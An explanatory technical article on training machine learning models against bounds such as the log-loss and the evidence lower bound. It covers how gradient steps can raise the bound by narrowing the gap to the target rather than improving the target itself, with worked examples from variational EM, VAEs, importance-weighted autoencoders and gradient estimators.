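# Training on bounds instead of targets, and how models exploit the gap

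## Bounds, targets and the gap between them

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, to raise or lower some quantity. Ideally, this is the quantity the designers care about, such as a classifier's error rate, the probability a generative model assigns to real data, or the reward an agent collects. Often designers can't compute that quantity, or can compute it but can't easily improve it in small steps, so they optimize a substitute.

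The *target* is the quantity the designer wants to improve. A *surrogate* is any computable quantity that training optimizes in the target's place. A *bound* is a surrogate guaranteed never to exceed the target (a lower bound) or never to fall below it (an upper bound). The *gap* is the distance between bound and target at a given parameter setting, and a bound is *tight* where its gap is zero or small. The gap usually varies with the parameters, so training can improve a bound by changing the gap while the target stays the same or gets worse.

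### Log-loss and classification error

Most classifiers train on a surrogate called the log-loss. Suppose a classifier assigns probability $p$ to the correct label of an example. If it draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, it errs on that example with probability $1-p$, and the average of $1-p$ over the data is the expected classification error. Le Roux (2018), in *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers*, takes this error as the target and notes that it is a highly nonconvex function of the parameters, which makes it hard to minimize. The log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, is much easier to work with, and it bounds the error from above. The proof rests on the fact that $t \ge 1 + \log t$ for every positive $t$. With $K$ classes, setting $t = Kp$ gives

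$$1 - p \;\le\; 1 - \frac{1 + \log K + \log p}{K}.$$

The right-hand side is a constant plus the log-loss divided by $K$, so minimizing the log-loss pushes down a ceiling on the error.

The two sides are equal at $p = 1/K$, which is roughly where a randomly initialized classifier starts, and the gap between them grows as $p$ moves away from that value. With two classes and $p = 0.01$, the error is 0.99 and the bound is about 2.46. The slopes differ even more, since a tiny increase in $p$ lowers the bound fifty times as fast as the error. Badly misclassified examples therefore dominate the gradient of the log-loss, and Le Roux argues that a model of limited capacity uses that capacity on hopeless cases instead of correcting examples near the decision boundary.

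Le Roux tested this by rebuilding the bound at intervals during training, so that it again equalled the error at the current parameters. On Covertype, a two-class dataset of 581,012 examples that a linear model underfits, the plain log-loss gave a test error of 36.3%. Rebuilding the bound reduced that to about 32.9%, whether training ran in 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds. The log-loss got worse as the classification error fell. On another dataset, Alpha, which a linear model quickly overfits, the test error was 21.8% with or without rebuilding.

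Le Roux does not recommend keeping the bound tight throughout training, because some of the log-loss's looseness is useful. Rebuilding the bound after every gradient step amounts to minimizing the error directly. An example that the model gets badly wrong early on then has almost no gradient, so the model may never learn to get it right.

According to *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012), minimizing the expected surrogate loss also minimizes the error if the loss is "classification calibrated" and the class of models is rich enough to contain the best possible predictor. A linear model on Covertype does not meet the richness condition. *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* (2017) states that without such assumptions, one cannot generally expect to minimize the error rate by minimizing a surrogate loss, which practitioners choose largely for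 computational reasons.

### The evidence lower bound

Classification error is computable and merely awkward. For many models with latent variables the target is out of reach altogether. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that helps to generate or explain the observed data. For a picture of a handwritten digit it might encode which digit it is, how far it slants and how thick the strokes are. The model specifies a distribution $p(z)$ over the latent variable $z$, called the *prior*, and a distribution $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ over data given $z$. The probability of an observed $x$ then takes in every value that $z$ could have had:

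$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x, z)\, dz.$$

*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) explains that this integral has no closed-form solution and no efficient estimator when a neural network defines $p_\theta(x \mid z)$. The integral's logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, is the target. The *posterior* $p_\theta(z \mid x)$, the distribution of the latent variable once the data are known, is hard to compute for the same reason. It equals $p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(x)$, and the numerator is easy to compute, so a way to compute the posterior would also give the likelihood.

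The way around is to choose some simpler distribution $q(z)$, the *approximate posterior*, and to multiply and divide by it inside the integral:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z)}\right].$$

The inequality is Jensen's. Because the logarithm curve bends downward, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. For 1 and 9, the log of the average is 1.61 and the average of the logs is 1.10. The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. It involves only $q$ and the joint probability, which is easy to compute, and one can estimate it by sampling from $q$.

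Jensen's inequality gives no account of how much the bound loses. Writing $p_\theta(x,z)$ as $p_\theta(z \mid x)\,p_\theta(x)$ does:

$$\text{ELBO} = \log p_\theta(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. The gap of the ELBO is exactly the error of the approximate posterior, measured by this divergence.

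A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) uses one neural network for each half of this construction. The *encoder* takes in $x$ and outputs the approximate posterior $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each coordinate of $z$. The *decoder* takes a $z$ sampled from that Gaussian and outputs a distribution over $x$. The prior is typically a standard Gaussian. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) rearranges the ELBO into a term that rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ minus the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the prior. The gap is a different KL divergence, from the encoder's output to the *posterior*. If the KL term in the ELBO dominates completely, the encoder's output carries no information about $x$, a failure that researchers call posterior collapse. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters $\phi$ and the decoder's parameters $\theta$ together by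 gradient ascent on the ELBO.

### Where a gradient step goes

Write $J$ for the target, $g$ for the gap and $L = J - g$ for a lower bound. Differentiation gives

$$\nabla L = \nabla J - \nabla g.$$

A gradient step on the bound is the sum of a step that raises the target and a step that shrinks the gap. The training algorithm computes only this sum, and when the two steps conflict, the sum follows the larger one.

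In a VAE, the log-likelihood $\log p_\theta(x)$ does not depend on the encoder, so an encoder update changes only the gap. This is harmless, because the encoder's only job is to reduce that gap. The decoder's parameters affect both the log-likelihood and the gap. A decoder update can therefore raise the ELBO by making the data more probable, or by making the model's own posterior simpler so that a plain Gaussian fits it better.

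Researchers differ on how much it matters that training on a bound also rewards shrinking the gap. Kingma and Welling present joint training as "two for one", since it approximately maximizes the likelihood and also improves the approximate posterior. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines*, attribute the success of variational learning to following the gradient of a bound, which tends to make the true posterior resemble the approximating one. Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, warn that joint optimization can confound gains in likelihood with reductions in the KL divergence. All three papers describe the same effect. Whether it does harm depends on how much likelihood the model loses in exchange for a simpler posterior, which can't be determined from the ELBO alone.

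The formula also shows that the gap affects the gradient only through its *slope*, not its size. A gap that is the same for every model has zero slope, so it does not bias training even if it is large. A small gap can bias training if it varies steeply from model to model. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008) conclude in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* that it matters more for learning that a bound is equally tight everywhere than that it is as tight as possible.

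### When the bound touches the target

Suppose the gap $g$ is zero at the current parameters $\theta_0$. The gap is never negative, so $\theta_0$ is a minimum of $g$, and a smooth function has zero gradient at a minimum. Hence $\nabla L = \nabla J$ at $\theta_0$, and the first small step changes the bound and the target by the same amount, to first order.

*Expectation-maximization* (EM), an older algorithm for latent-variable models, relies on this. It applies to models simple enough that one can compute the posterior exactly. Its first step sets $q$ to the exact posterior under $\theta_0$, which closes the gap. Its next step holds $q$ fixed and maximizes the bound over the parameters, arriving at $\theta_1$. Then

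$$J(\theta_1) \ge L(\theta_1) \ge L(\theta_0) = J(\theta_0).$$

The left inequality holds because $L$ is a lower bound, the middle one because $\theta_1$ maximizes $L$, and the equality because the bound equals the target at $\theta_0$. The likelihood therefore cannot decrease. At $\theta_1$ there is usually a gap between the bound and the target again, so the algorithm recomputes the posterior and repeats the process.

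*Incremental Majorization-Minimization Optimization with Application to Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Mairal, 2014) places EM in a large family of methods, called majorization-minimization, that repeatedly build a bound touching the target and optimize it. In minimization, the bounds lie above the target. Under Mairal's definition, the gap between bound and target must have zero value and zero slope at the current point, and its slope must change at a limited rate. The gap then grows no faster than the square of the distance from that point, so the bound stays close to the target over short moves but may not over long ones. Le Roux's rebuilt bounds for classifiers also match the target in value and slope where they touch it.

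Shifting the surrogate vertically does no harm here either. *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (2020) points out that the usual EM surrogate does not touch the target, but that subtracting an entropy constant makes them touch without moving the surrogate's optimum.

EM needs the exact posterior, which a VAE lacks. If $q$ has to come from a restricted family such as Gaussians, the best available $q$ still leaves a gap $g(\theta_0)$. The last link of the chain then becomes $L(\theta_0) = J(\theta_0) - g(\theta_0)$, so the target can fall by as much as $g(\theta_0)$ in one round.

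### How much target a bound can cost

Now suppose that training succeeds completely and finds the model $\hat\theta$ with the highest possible $L$. Let $\theta^*$ be the model with the highest $J$. Substituting $J = L + g$ for both models gives

$$J(\theta^*) - J(\hat\theta) = \big[L(\theta^*) - L(\hat\theta)\big] + g(\theta^*) - g(\hat\theta) \;\le\; g(\theta^*) - g(\hat\theta).$$

The bracketed term is never positive because $\hat\theta$ maximizes $L$. Choosing $\hat\theta$ instead of the best model therefore lowers the target by at most the gap at the best model minus the gap at $\hat\theta$.

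Two models are enough for an example:

| Model | Target | Gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| B | −1.3 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

Model A is better, but maximizing the bound selects B, whose target value is 0.3 lower. The inequality allowed a loss of up to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both gaps were 5.0, the bounds would be −6.0 for A and −6.3 for B, so maximizing the bound would select A, although both bounds would be far looser. It would also select A if a better approximation reduced A's gap below 0.5.

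The proof never used the fact that $g$ is non-negative, so it covers surrogates that are not bounds. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a related result for an arbitrary surrogate and an arbitrary set of choices:

$$J(\theta^*) - J(\hat\theta) \le \inf_\theta \Big( [J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)] + [J(\theta) - L(\theta)] \Big) + \sup_\theta \big( L(\theta) - J(\theta) \big).$$

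Their point is that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. The infimum is small if there is at least one good model that the surrogate does not badly underrate, but the supremum is small only if the surrogate overrates no model by much, which is unlikely among a vast number of models. A lower bound never overrates a model, so the supremum is at most zero. This is a strong reason to prefer a lower bound to an ordinary estimate of the target, even when the estimate is closer on average.

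Designers can rarely evaluate these limits, since measuring the gap requires measuring the target. *One-sided certification of surrogate near-minimizers* (2026) examines what a partial check can guarantee when the target is to be minimized. Verifying only that the surrogate does not understate the target at the models it selects leaves the possible loss unlimited, because a valid bound can be so loose that minimizing it does not help minimize the target. The loss is limited if designers also have an upper bound on the surrogate's minimum and a certified lower bound on the target.

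### Which way to push a bound

Moving from A to B raises the lower bound from −1.8 to −1.5 while the target drops from −1.0 to −1.3. Training has still gained something, though less than it seems. The bound now guarantees a target of at least −1.5 instead of −1.8, but the target can still fall as long as it doesn't go below the bound.

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh train a many-layered generative model one layer at a time. They freeze a lower layer, along with its approximate posterior, and then train the higher layers to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood can fall while the bound rises, but it can never fall below its value at the moment of freezing, because the bound is tight at that moment. They note that this guarantee does not hold for contrastive divergence, the faster learning rule they use in practice.

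Pushing a lower bound down does not guarantee that the target falls. Suppose a designer wants to reduce the target, for instance to make a bad output less probable, and drives $L$ from −1.8 to −6.0. The target may still be at −1.0, with a gap of 5.0. Gradient descent makes this a real risk because each step follows $-\nabla L = -\nabla J + \nabla g$, and the $\nabla g$ term pushes the gap wider.

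A Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units whose log-likelihood contains, with a minus sign, the logarithm of a sum over every configuration of the network. Salakhutdinov and Hinton observe that using a variational approximation for this negative term produces a gradient that tends to make the approximation worse. They think this probably explains why attempts to train the machines that way failed decades ago. Their own procedure keeps the variational approximation for the positive term and estimates the negative one by sampling.

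Lowering an upper bound reduces the maximum value the target can take, though the target can still rise as long as it stays within the bound. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the target rises, because the gap between them can grow instead. So a designer who wants more of something should raise a lower bound on it, and one who wants less should lower an upper bound, as log-loss training does with classification error.

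### Rewards, policies and the meaning of "exploit"

Reinforcement learning needs both directions at once. It treats the model as a *policy* $\pi_\theta$, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or outputs. For a language model, $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability of response $x$ to prompt $c$. The target is the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(c,x)]$ over responses that the policy generates, and its gradient, the *policy gradient*, is

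$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(c,x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x \mid c)\big].$$

Training samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Most methods replace the raw reward with the *advantage*, which is how much better a response scored than a baseline such as the average for the same prompt. A response that scored worse than the baseline has a negative advantage, and the update lowers its probability. Training often makes several updates on one batch of responses, during which the policy drifts away from the one that produced them. The *probability ratio* measures this drift. It is the probability of a response under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it.

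Computing $\log \pi_\theta$ exactly takes little compute for an ordinary language model, but not for a diffusion language model. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) points out that if the ELBO replaces $\log \pi_\theta$, training lowers a lower bound whenever the advantage is negative.

For all of these methods, to *exploit* the gap means to improve the surrogate by changing the gap, whether or not there is any intent. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) uses the word in much the same way for a search over engineering designs, which can move toward designds where the surrogate is inaccurate even when the surrogate's parameters are frozen. Since $L = J - g$, any rise in a lower bound equals the change in the target minus the change in the gap. In the move from A to B, the gap shrank by 0.6 and the target fell by 0.3, so the bound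 rose by 0.3. An encoder update that tightens the ELBO also raises the bound by shrinking the gap, but it does not lower the target.

Telling these cases apart requires measuring the target without relying on the bound. This is sometimes easy, as with Le Roux's test errors on Covertype. For a latent-variable model, it may require computing the exact likelihood in a model small enough to allow it, or using a slower, tighter estimate than the one used in training.

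## Variational learning when the bound is loose, and when it is tightened

Turner and colleagues based their advice about evenly tight bounds on time-series models small enough to solve exactly. They studied *variational expectation-maximization*, the form of EM in which the approximate posterior $q$ must come from a restricted family. A time series has a latent state at every step, and the simplest family, *mean-field*, treats those states as independent. They found that the approximate posterior is too narrow, often most so where it is least accurate, and that the parameter estimates are biased toward values at which the bound is tighter.

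### Uncertainty that does not pass through time

Suppose each state equals $\lambda$ times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. When $\lambda$ is close to 1, the state changes slowly, and its overall variance, $\sigma^2/(1-\lambda^2)$, is much larger than $\sigma^2$. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, approximate two successive states of this process by independent Gaussians. The best such approximation gives each state a variance of only $\sigma^2$, which is its variance when the other state is known exactly. This is a fraction $1-\lambda^2$ of the true variance, or 19% at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 2% at $\lambda = 0.99$.

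The cause is the direction of the KL divergence in the ELBO. The divergence averages over $q$, so it heavily penalizes $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but barely penalizes it for missing regions where the posterior has plenty. When two states are strongly correlated, their posterior is a long, thin ridge. An approximation with independent coordinates can't tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks until it fits inside.

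Discrete states behave in much the same way. If a two-state switch rarely flips, successive states are nearly always both on or both off, and the two cases are equally likely. The factorized approximation puts almost all of its probability on one of them.

In a longer series, the mean-field update for each state uses the means of its two neighbours and ignores their variances. A state between two very uncertain neighbours therefore looks as well determined as one between two known values.

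### Parameters drawn toward a tighter bound

The second problem already appears with two variables. Let the true posterior be a Gaussian over two variables, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be $r$. The best factorized Gaussian has the right means but gives each variable a variance of $1-r^2$. For this kind of approximation the KL divergence is half the logarithm of a ratio of determinants, that of the true covariance matrix over that of the approximate one:

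$$g(r) = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1-r^2}{(1-r^2)^2} = -\tfrac12 \ln(1-r^2).$$

| Correlation $r$ | Variance under $q$ | Gap (nats) | Slope of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 50 |

Suppose the correlation $r$ depends on parameters the model is learning. At the parameters with the highest likelihood, the log-likelihood is flat, but the gap between it and the bound still grows with $r$, so the bound falls as $r$ increases. Gradient ascent on the bound therefore weakens the correlation until weakening it further would lower the log-likelihood by more than it narrows the gap.

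Turner and colleagues examined the effect in a model with two latent chains and two time steps. Each observation is the sum of the two chains' current states plus noise of variance $\sigma_y^2$. In the posterior, states of the same chain are correlated across time because of $\lambda$. The two chains are also correlated with each other at each step. The observation constrains the sum of their states, so if one is higher, the other is probably lower. This is called *explaining away*, and it is stronger when the observation noise is small.

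They compared mean-field, which ignores both kinds of correlation, with two richer approximations that each keep one kind. The gap has a closed form here. At one of their settings, with $\lambda = 0.9$, $\sigma_y^2 = 0.43$ and a state noise variance $\sigma_x^2$ of 0.19, the gaps and their slopes work out as follows, in nats per sequence:

| Correlations that $q$ keeps | Gap | Slope in $\lambda$ | Slope in $\sigma_y^2$ |
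|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean-field) | 1.06 | 5.07 | −0.01 |
| Between chains | 0.96 | 5.07 | 0.32 |
| Through time | 0.56 | 3.65 | −0.92 |

All three gaps widen as $\lambda$ rises, and all three approximations underestimate $\lambda$. At high values of $\lambda$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the bias of the two approximations that ignore correlations through time is almost 1, nearly the entire value of the parameter. These two give identical estimates of $\lambda$, although the mean-field bound is looser, because their gaps have the same slope in $\lambda$. The approximation that keeps the correlations through time always gave the smallest bias in $\lambda$.

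The ranking changes for the observation noise, $\sigma_y^2$. The approximation that keeps correlations through time has the smallest gap, but it overestimates $\sigma_y^2$ because the gap narrows as the noise increases. The approximation that keeps correlations between chains underestimates $\sigma_y^2$. The two effects nearly cancel in mean-field, which gives the best estimate despite having the loosest bound. Turner and colleagues found that this held over a fairly large part of the parameter range, so a richer approximation does not always reduce the bias.

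Mean-field lost this advantage when $\lambda$ and $\sigma_y^2$ were estimated together. The biases were often very large, and the tightness of the bound was a helpful but inaccurate guide to which approximation was better. Different true parameters could also lead to the same estimate, so the bias cannot be corrected afterwards. Estimating all three parameters together made the biases even larger.

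Reducing $q$ to a single best guess for the latent states is worse. Optimization can then find states that explain the data perfectly, so the estimated observation noise falls to zero and the objective goes to infinity.

The technical report also covers factor analysis, which models each observation as a weighted combination of latent factors. Explaining away is strongest when two weight vectors point in similar directions, so mean-field learning makes the vectors more orthogonal than they should be. It also underestimates their lengths, which can remove a factor from the model, a problem related to posterior collapse in VAEs.

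The other case is a small version of independent component analysis, in which each latent variable is a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian. The difference in width determines how sparse the variable is, where a sparse variable is usually near zero but occasionally large. The likelihood peaks at the true sparseness, but the bound peaks at a sparseness of zero. At that point the two Gaussians are identical, the posterior is simple, and the approximation is exact. Training on the bound would therefore remove the sparseness that the model was built to find.

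### More data does not remove the bias

These results are not due to a shortage of data. Turner and colleagues used more than 10,000 samples, enough for the maximum-likelihood estimates to match the true parameters almost exactly. Each new sequence adds to both the gap and the log-likelihood, so more data does not change the balance between them.

Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2022), in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, turned this observation into a set of proofs. They show that variational estimates are *consistent*, meaning that they converge to the true parameters as the series grows longer, if the gap at the true parameters, divided by the number of observations, shrinks to zero. The bound then reaches the log-likelihood's peak at the true parameters and is lower everywhere else, because it can't exceed the log-likelihood.

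Their example is about as simple as a state-space model can be. The latent state follows $X_{t+1} = \rho X_t + \text{noise}$, the observation is $Y_t = \alpha X_t + \text{noise}$, and both noises have the same known variance. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same kind of correlation through time as the states themselves. With that correlation fixed at its true value, they prove two results:

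- If $\rho$ is known to be 0, the estimate of $\alpha$ is consistent only if the true $\alpha$ is 0.
- If $\alpha$ is known to be 0, the estimate of $\rho$ is consistent only if the true $\rho$ is 0.

Optimizing the approximation's correlation does not correct the estimates. When $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are both unknown, the bound's limit peaks at $\alpha = 0$ and the smallest $\rho$ the designer allows. The states then do not affect the observations, which is the only case where an approximate posterior that ignores the data can be correct.

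The approximate posterior in the example has mean zero whatever the observations are, which limits how far the result extends. In a VAE's encoder or Turner and colleagues' mean-field updates, the mean adapts to the observations. Frazier and colleagues argue that methods with adaptive means are also unlikely to be consistent, but they do not prove it. They also say the gap per observation must vanish, but their lemma shows only that this is sufficient for consistency. A large gap would do no harm if it were the same at every parameter value.

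In simulations, methods that approximated the latent states estimated the model less accurately than methods that sampled the states from their exact posterior. Differences in predictive accuracy were often small over short evaluation periods, but for some data-generating processes they became clear over longer periods.

Frazier and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to replace the approximate posterior of the states with a particle filter, a simulation method that gives an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. The expected logarithm of that estimate is again a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Under a standard assumption, using enough particles to hold the variance of the log-estimate at $s^2$ gives a total gap of $s^2/2$ regardless of the length of the series, so the gap per observation shrinks to zero as the series grows.

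### Averaging several samples before taking the logarithm

Autoencoders can use the same principle. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, keep the architecture of the VAE and change the bound. The encoder's distribution supplies $K$ independent samples of the latent variable, each with an *importance weight* $w_k$:

$$L_K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K \sim q_\phi}\!\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\right], \qquad w_k = \frac{p_\theta(x,z_k)}{q_\phi(z_k \mid x)}.$$

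With $K=1$ this is the ELBO. Each weight has expected value $p_\theta(x)$, so by Jensen's inequality $L_K$ never exceeds $\log p_\theta(x)$.

The bound never gets looser as $K$ grows. The average of $K+1$ weights equals the average of the $K+1$ smaller averages formed by leaving out one weight at a time, so Jensen's inequality again gives $L_{K+1} \ge L_K$. If the weights are bounded, their average converges to $p_\theta(x)$ and $L_K$ converges to the log-likelihood, whatever the encoder is.

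If a weight is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the bound rises from 1.10 with one sample to 1.35 with two and 1.50 with four, toward the target of 1.61.

Burda and colleagues wanted a bound that constrains the encoder less than the ELBO does. The ELBO averages logarithms, so it falls sharply if even a few samples explain the data badly, whereas their bound takes the logarithm of an average, which stays high as long as some samples explain the data well. They suggest that an encoder may be good enough even if it puts only 20% of its samples in the right region, so the decoder can have posteriors that a simple Gaussian fits poorly.

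Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017), in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders*, describe the same procedure as optimizing the ordinary ELBO with a more complex approximate posterior. On this view, the weights reshape the encoder's simple distribution into one closer to the true posterior.

Burda and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and estimated the test log-likelihood with a much tighter 5,000-sample bound. With one layer of latent variables, the VAE scored −86.76 nats. The importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE) reached −85.54 with $K=5$ and −84.78 with $K=50$. Averaging the VAE's gradient over 50 samples, without changing its bound, raised its score only to −86.35. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets, increasing the IWAE's $K$ from 1 to 50 raised the score from −108.11 to −104.67.

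They then took their trained one-layer MNIST models and continued training each on the other's bound:

| First trained on | Then trained on | Test log-likelihood | Active latent dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 50-sample bound | −86.76 → −84.88 | 19 → 22 |
| 50-sample bound | ELBO | −84.78 → −86.02 | 25 → 23 |

The second row is direct evidence that training exploited the gap. Further training of the better model on the looser bound lowered its test log-likelihood by 1.24 nats and made two of its latent dimensions inactive. Burda and colleagues conclude that latent dimensions become inactive more because of the objective than because of any difficulty in optimizing it.

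### A better bound and a noisier encoder gradient

The 50-sample bound improves the decoder's objective, but Rainforth and colleagues found that it can make the encoder harder to train. Training estimates each gradient from random samples. The estimate's *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of its expected value divided by its standard deviation. If the ratio is close to zero, an update is about as likely to move a parameter in the wrong direction as the right one.

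They considered an estimate that averages $M$ independent copies of the $K$-sample bound, and proved that for large $K$

$$\text{SNR}(\theta) \propto \sqrt{MK}, \qquad \text{SNR}(\phi) \propto \sqrt{M/K}.$$

Raising $K$ helps the decoder parameters $\theta$ but harms the encoder parameters $\phi$. At $K=64$ and $M=1$, this scaling implies that the signal-to-noise ratio of the encoder's gradient is one eighth of its single-sample value. Restoring the original ratio would take $M=64$ copies, or 4,096 samples in total.

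An encoder update can only change the gap. As $K$ grows the gap closes for any encoder, and the encoder's reason to change disappears with it. The expected gradient is approximately

$$-\frac{\nabla_\phi \operatorname{Var}[w]}{2K\,p_\theta(x)^2},$$

which shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, while the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. The decoder doesn't have this problem, because its expected gradient converges to the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is generally not zero.

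The formula also implies that, for large $K$, the encoder's expected gradient points toward lower variance of the weights, which is the right aim when the encoder is used to help estimate the likelihood. Using more samples therefore improves the direction of the expected gradient but makes the estimate of it noisier.

To test which effect was larger, Rainforth and colleagues computed 10,000 gradient estimates near the optimum of a Gaussian model with 20 latent dimensions and 1,024 data points. The encoder's signal-to-noise ratio fell at the predicted rate as $K$ increased from 1. Increasing $K$ also made the encoder's individual updates less accurate, even when they measured accuracy against the expected gradient at $K=1000$. The decoder's ratio first fell and then rose, because its expected gradient at $K=1$ pointed in the opposite direction from its gradient in the limit of large $K$.

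They proposed three hybrid objectives, each of which uses a fixed budget of samples differently:

- **MIWAE** averages several smaller multi-sample bounds, for example four bounds with 16 samples each.
- **CIWAE** takes a weighted average of the ELBO and the multi-sample bound, so that the ELBO still provides a signal when the other gradient fades.
- **PIWAE** trains the decoder on the full multi-sample bound and the encoder on the MIWAE objective.

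On MNIST with a budget of 64 samples, an IWAE trained directly on the 64-sample bound reached a test value of −86.11 on that bound. PIWAE with four groups of 16 reached −85.68, and CIWAE with a 5% share of the ELBO reached −85.91. Both did better than the IWAE on the bound it was trained to maximize, so its weakness lay in the optimization. The differences are modest, though, and PIWAE's gain in estimated log-likelihood, from −84.52 to −84.40, was within the variation between runs.

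### Repairing the gradient estimator

In *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018), Tucker, Lawson and colleagues accept the signal-to-noise result but attribute it to the standard estimator instead of the bound. An expected gradient that shrinks to zero is harmless if the noise shrinks faster.

The standard estimator relies on *reparameterization*. For a Gaussian encoder, it writes each sample as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise that does not depend on the encoder. The encoder's parameters then affect a weight in two ways: they move the sample $z$, and they change the density $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ in the denominator. The second effect contributes much of the noise. An earlier method simply dropped it, which Tucker and colleagues show to be biased when $K>1$. They instead apply reparameterization a second time, to the noisy term.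 After some cancellation, the encoder's gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\phi L_K = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{k=1}^K \left(\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^{\!2} \frac{\partial \log w_k}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \phi}\right].$$

Squaring the normalized weights helps because each weight is typically about $1/K$, so each term has size $1/K^2$. The sum of $K$ such terms has a mean of order $1/K$, as before, but its random variation is of order $\sqrt K / K^2 = K^{-3/2}$. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore *grows* as $\sqrt K$, as it does for the decoder. Tucker and colleagues give this scaling argument informally and confirm it in the same kind of Gaussian model. The estimator is unbiased, takes no more computation, and has zero variance when the encoder matches the true posterior.

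It also improved test performance on MNIST, on Omniglot, and on predicting the bottom half of a digit from its top half. Two biased estimators did better than the new unbiased one on ordinary MNIST modelling, but they did worse than the unbiased estimators on the half-digit task.

Rudner, Key and colleagues (2021), in *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, found the same failure and the same fix in deep Gaussian processes, which stack layers of random functions. The multi-sample bound for these models contains an extra KL term and never becomes fully tight, yet the gradient for the latent variables' approximate posterior still degrades to noise. This happens because the average weight converges to a value that does not depend on the approximate posterior, and that value need not be the target.

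Reparameterization requires latent variables that vary smoothly with the encoder's parameters, so it does not work for discrete ones, such as the words in a language model's reasoning trace. For these, researchers use *score-function* estimators, which multiply the gradient of each sample's log-probability by a measure of how good the sample was. VIMCO, a widely used version, reduces the noise by comparing the bound with its value when a typical weight replaces the sample's own.

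Daudel, Tran and Zhang (2026), in *Control Variate Design for Score-Function Gradient Estimators in Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, prove that VIMCO's signal-to-noise ratio also vanishes as the number of samples grows. They trace this to the value that replaces each sample's own weight, which in standard VIMCO is the arithmetic or geometric mean of the other weights. With many samples, the best fixed value for the ordinary multi-sample bound is zero, which makes the ratio grow with the square root of the number of samples. But if a few samples dominate the average, this improvement may appear only at impractically large sample sizes. Their new estimators keep the square-root scaling and have zero variance when the approximate posterior is exact.

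Daudel and colleagues also study a family of bounds that raises each weight to the power $1-\alpha$ before averaging and rescales the logarithm by $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0$ this is the multi-sample bound, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the ELBO. For values in between, the bound generally stays below the log-likelihood however many samples it uses. The gap that remains as the number of samples grows depends on the approximate posterior, so the expected training gradient generally does not vanish.

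A standard gradient step treats the parameters of a Gaussian as ordinary coordinates. In *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound*, Jiang, Matsubara and Tran (2026) instead take the steepest step under a distance that measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The signal-to-noise ratio of the full gradient then grows at least as fast as $\sqrt K$, but this gradient is generally intractable. The version restricted to Gaussians is practical to compute, and its signal-to-noise ratio does not vanish as $K$ grows.

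### A small gap and a flat gap

These repairs help train the encoder on its own objective, but they do not change how much the bound improves when the decoder's posterior becomes simpler. That improvement depends on how the gap varies with the decoder's parameters.

Adding samples and enriching the approximate posterior have different effects on how the gap varies with the parameters. For large $K$, the gap of the multi-sample bound is approximately $\operatorname{Var}[w] / (2K\,p_\theta(x)^2)$. Doubling $K$ roughly halves the gap at each parameter setting, so it also roughly halves the slope. In Turner and colleagues' two-chain model, keeping the correlations through time nearly halved the gap but changed its slope in the observation noise from almost zero to −0.92. The approximation improved much more at some parameter values than at others, so the gap now pushed training toward different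 values. The halving rule for $K$ holds only when there are enough samples to estimate the likelihood well. If a few very large weights dominate the average, the gap can shrink slowly for complicated models and quickly for simple ones.

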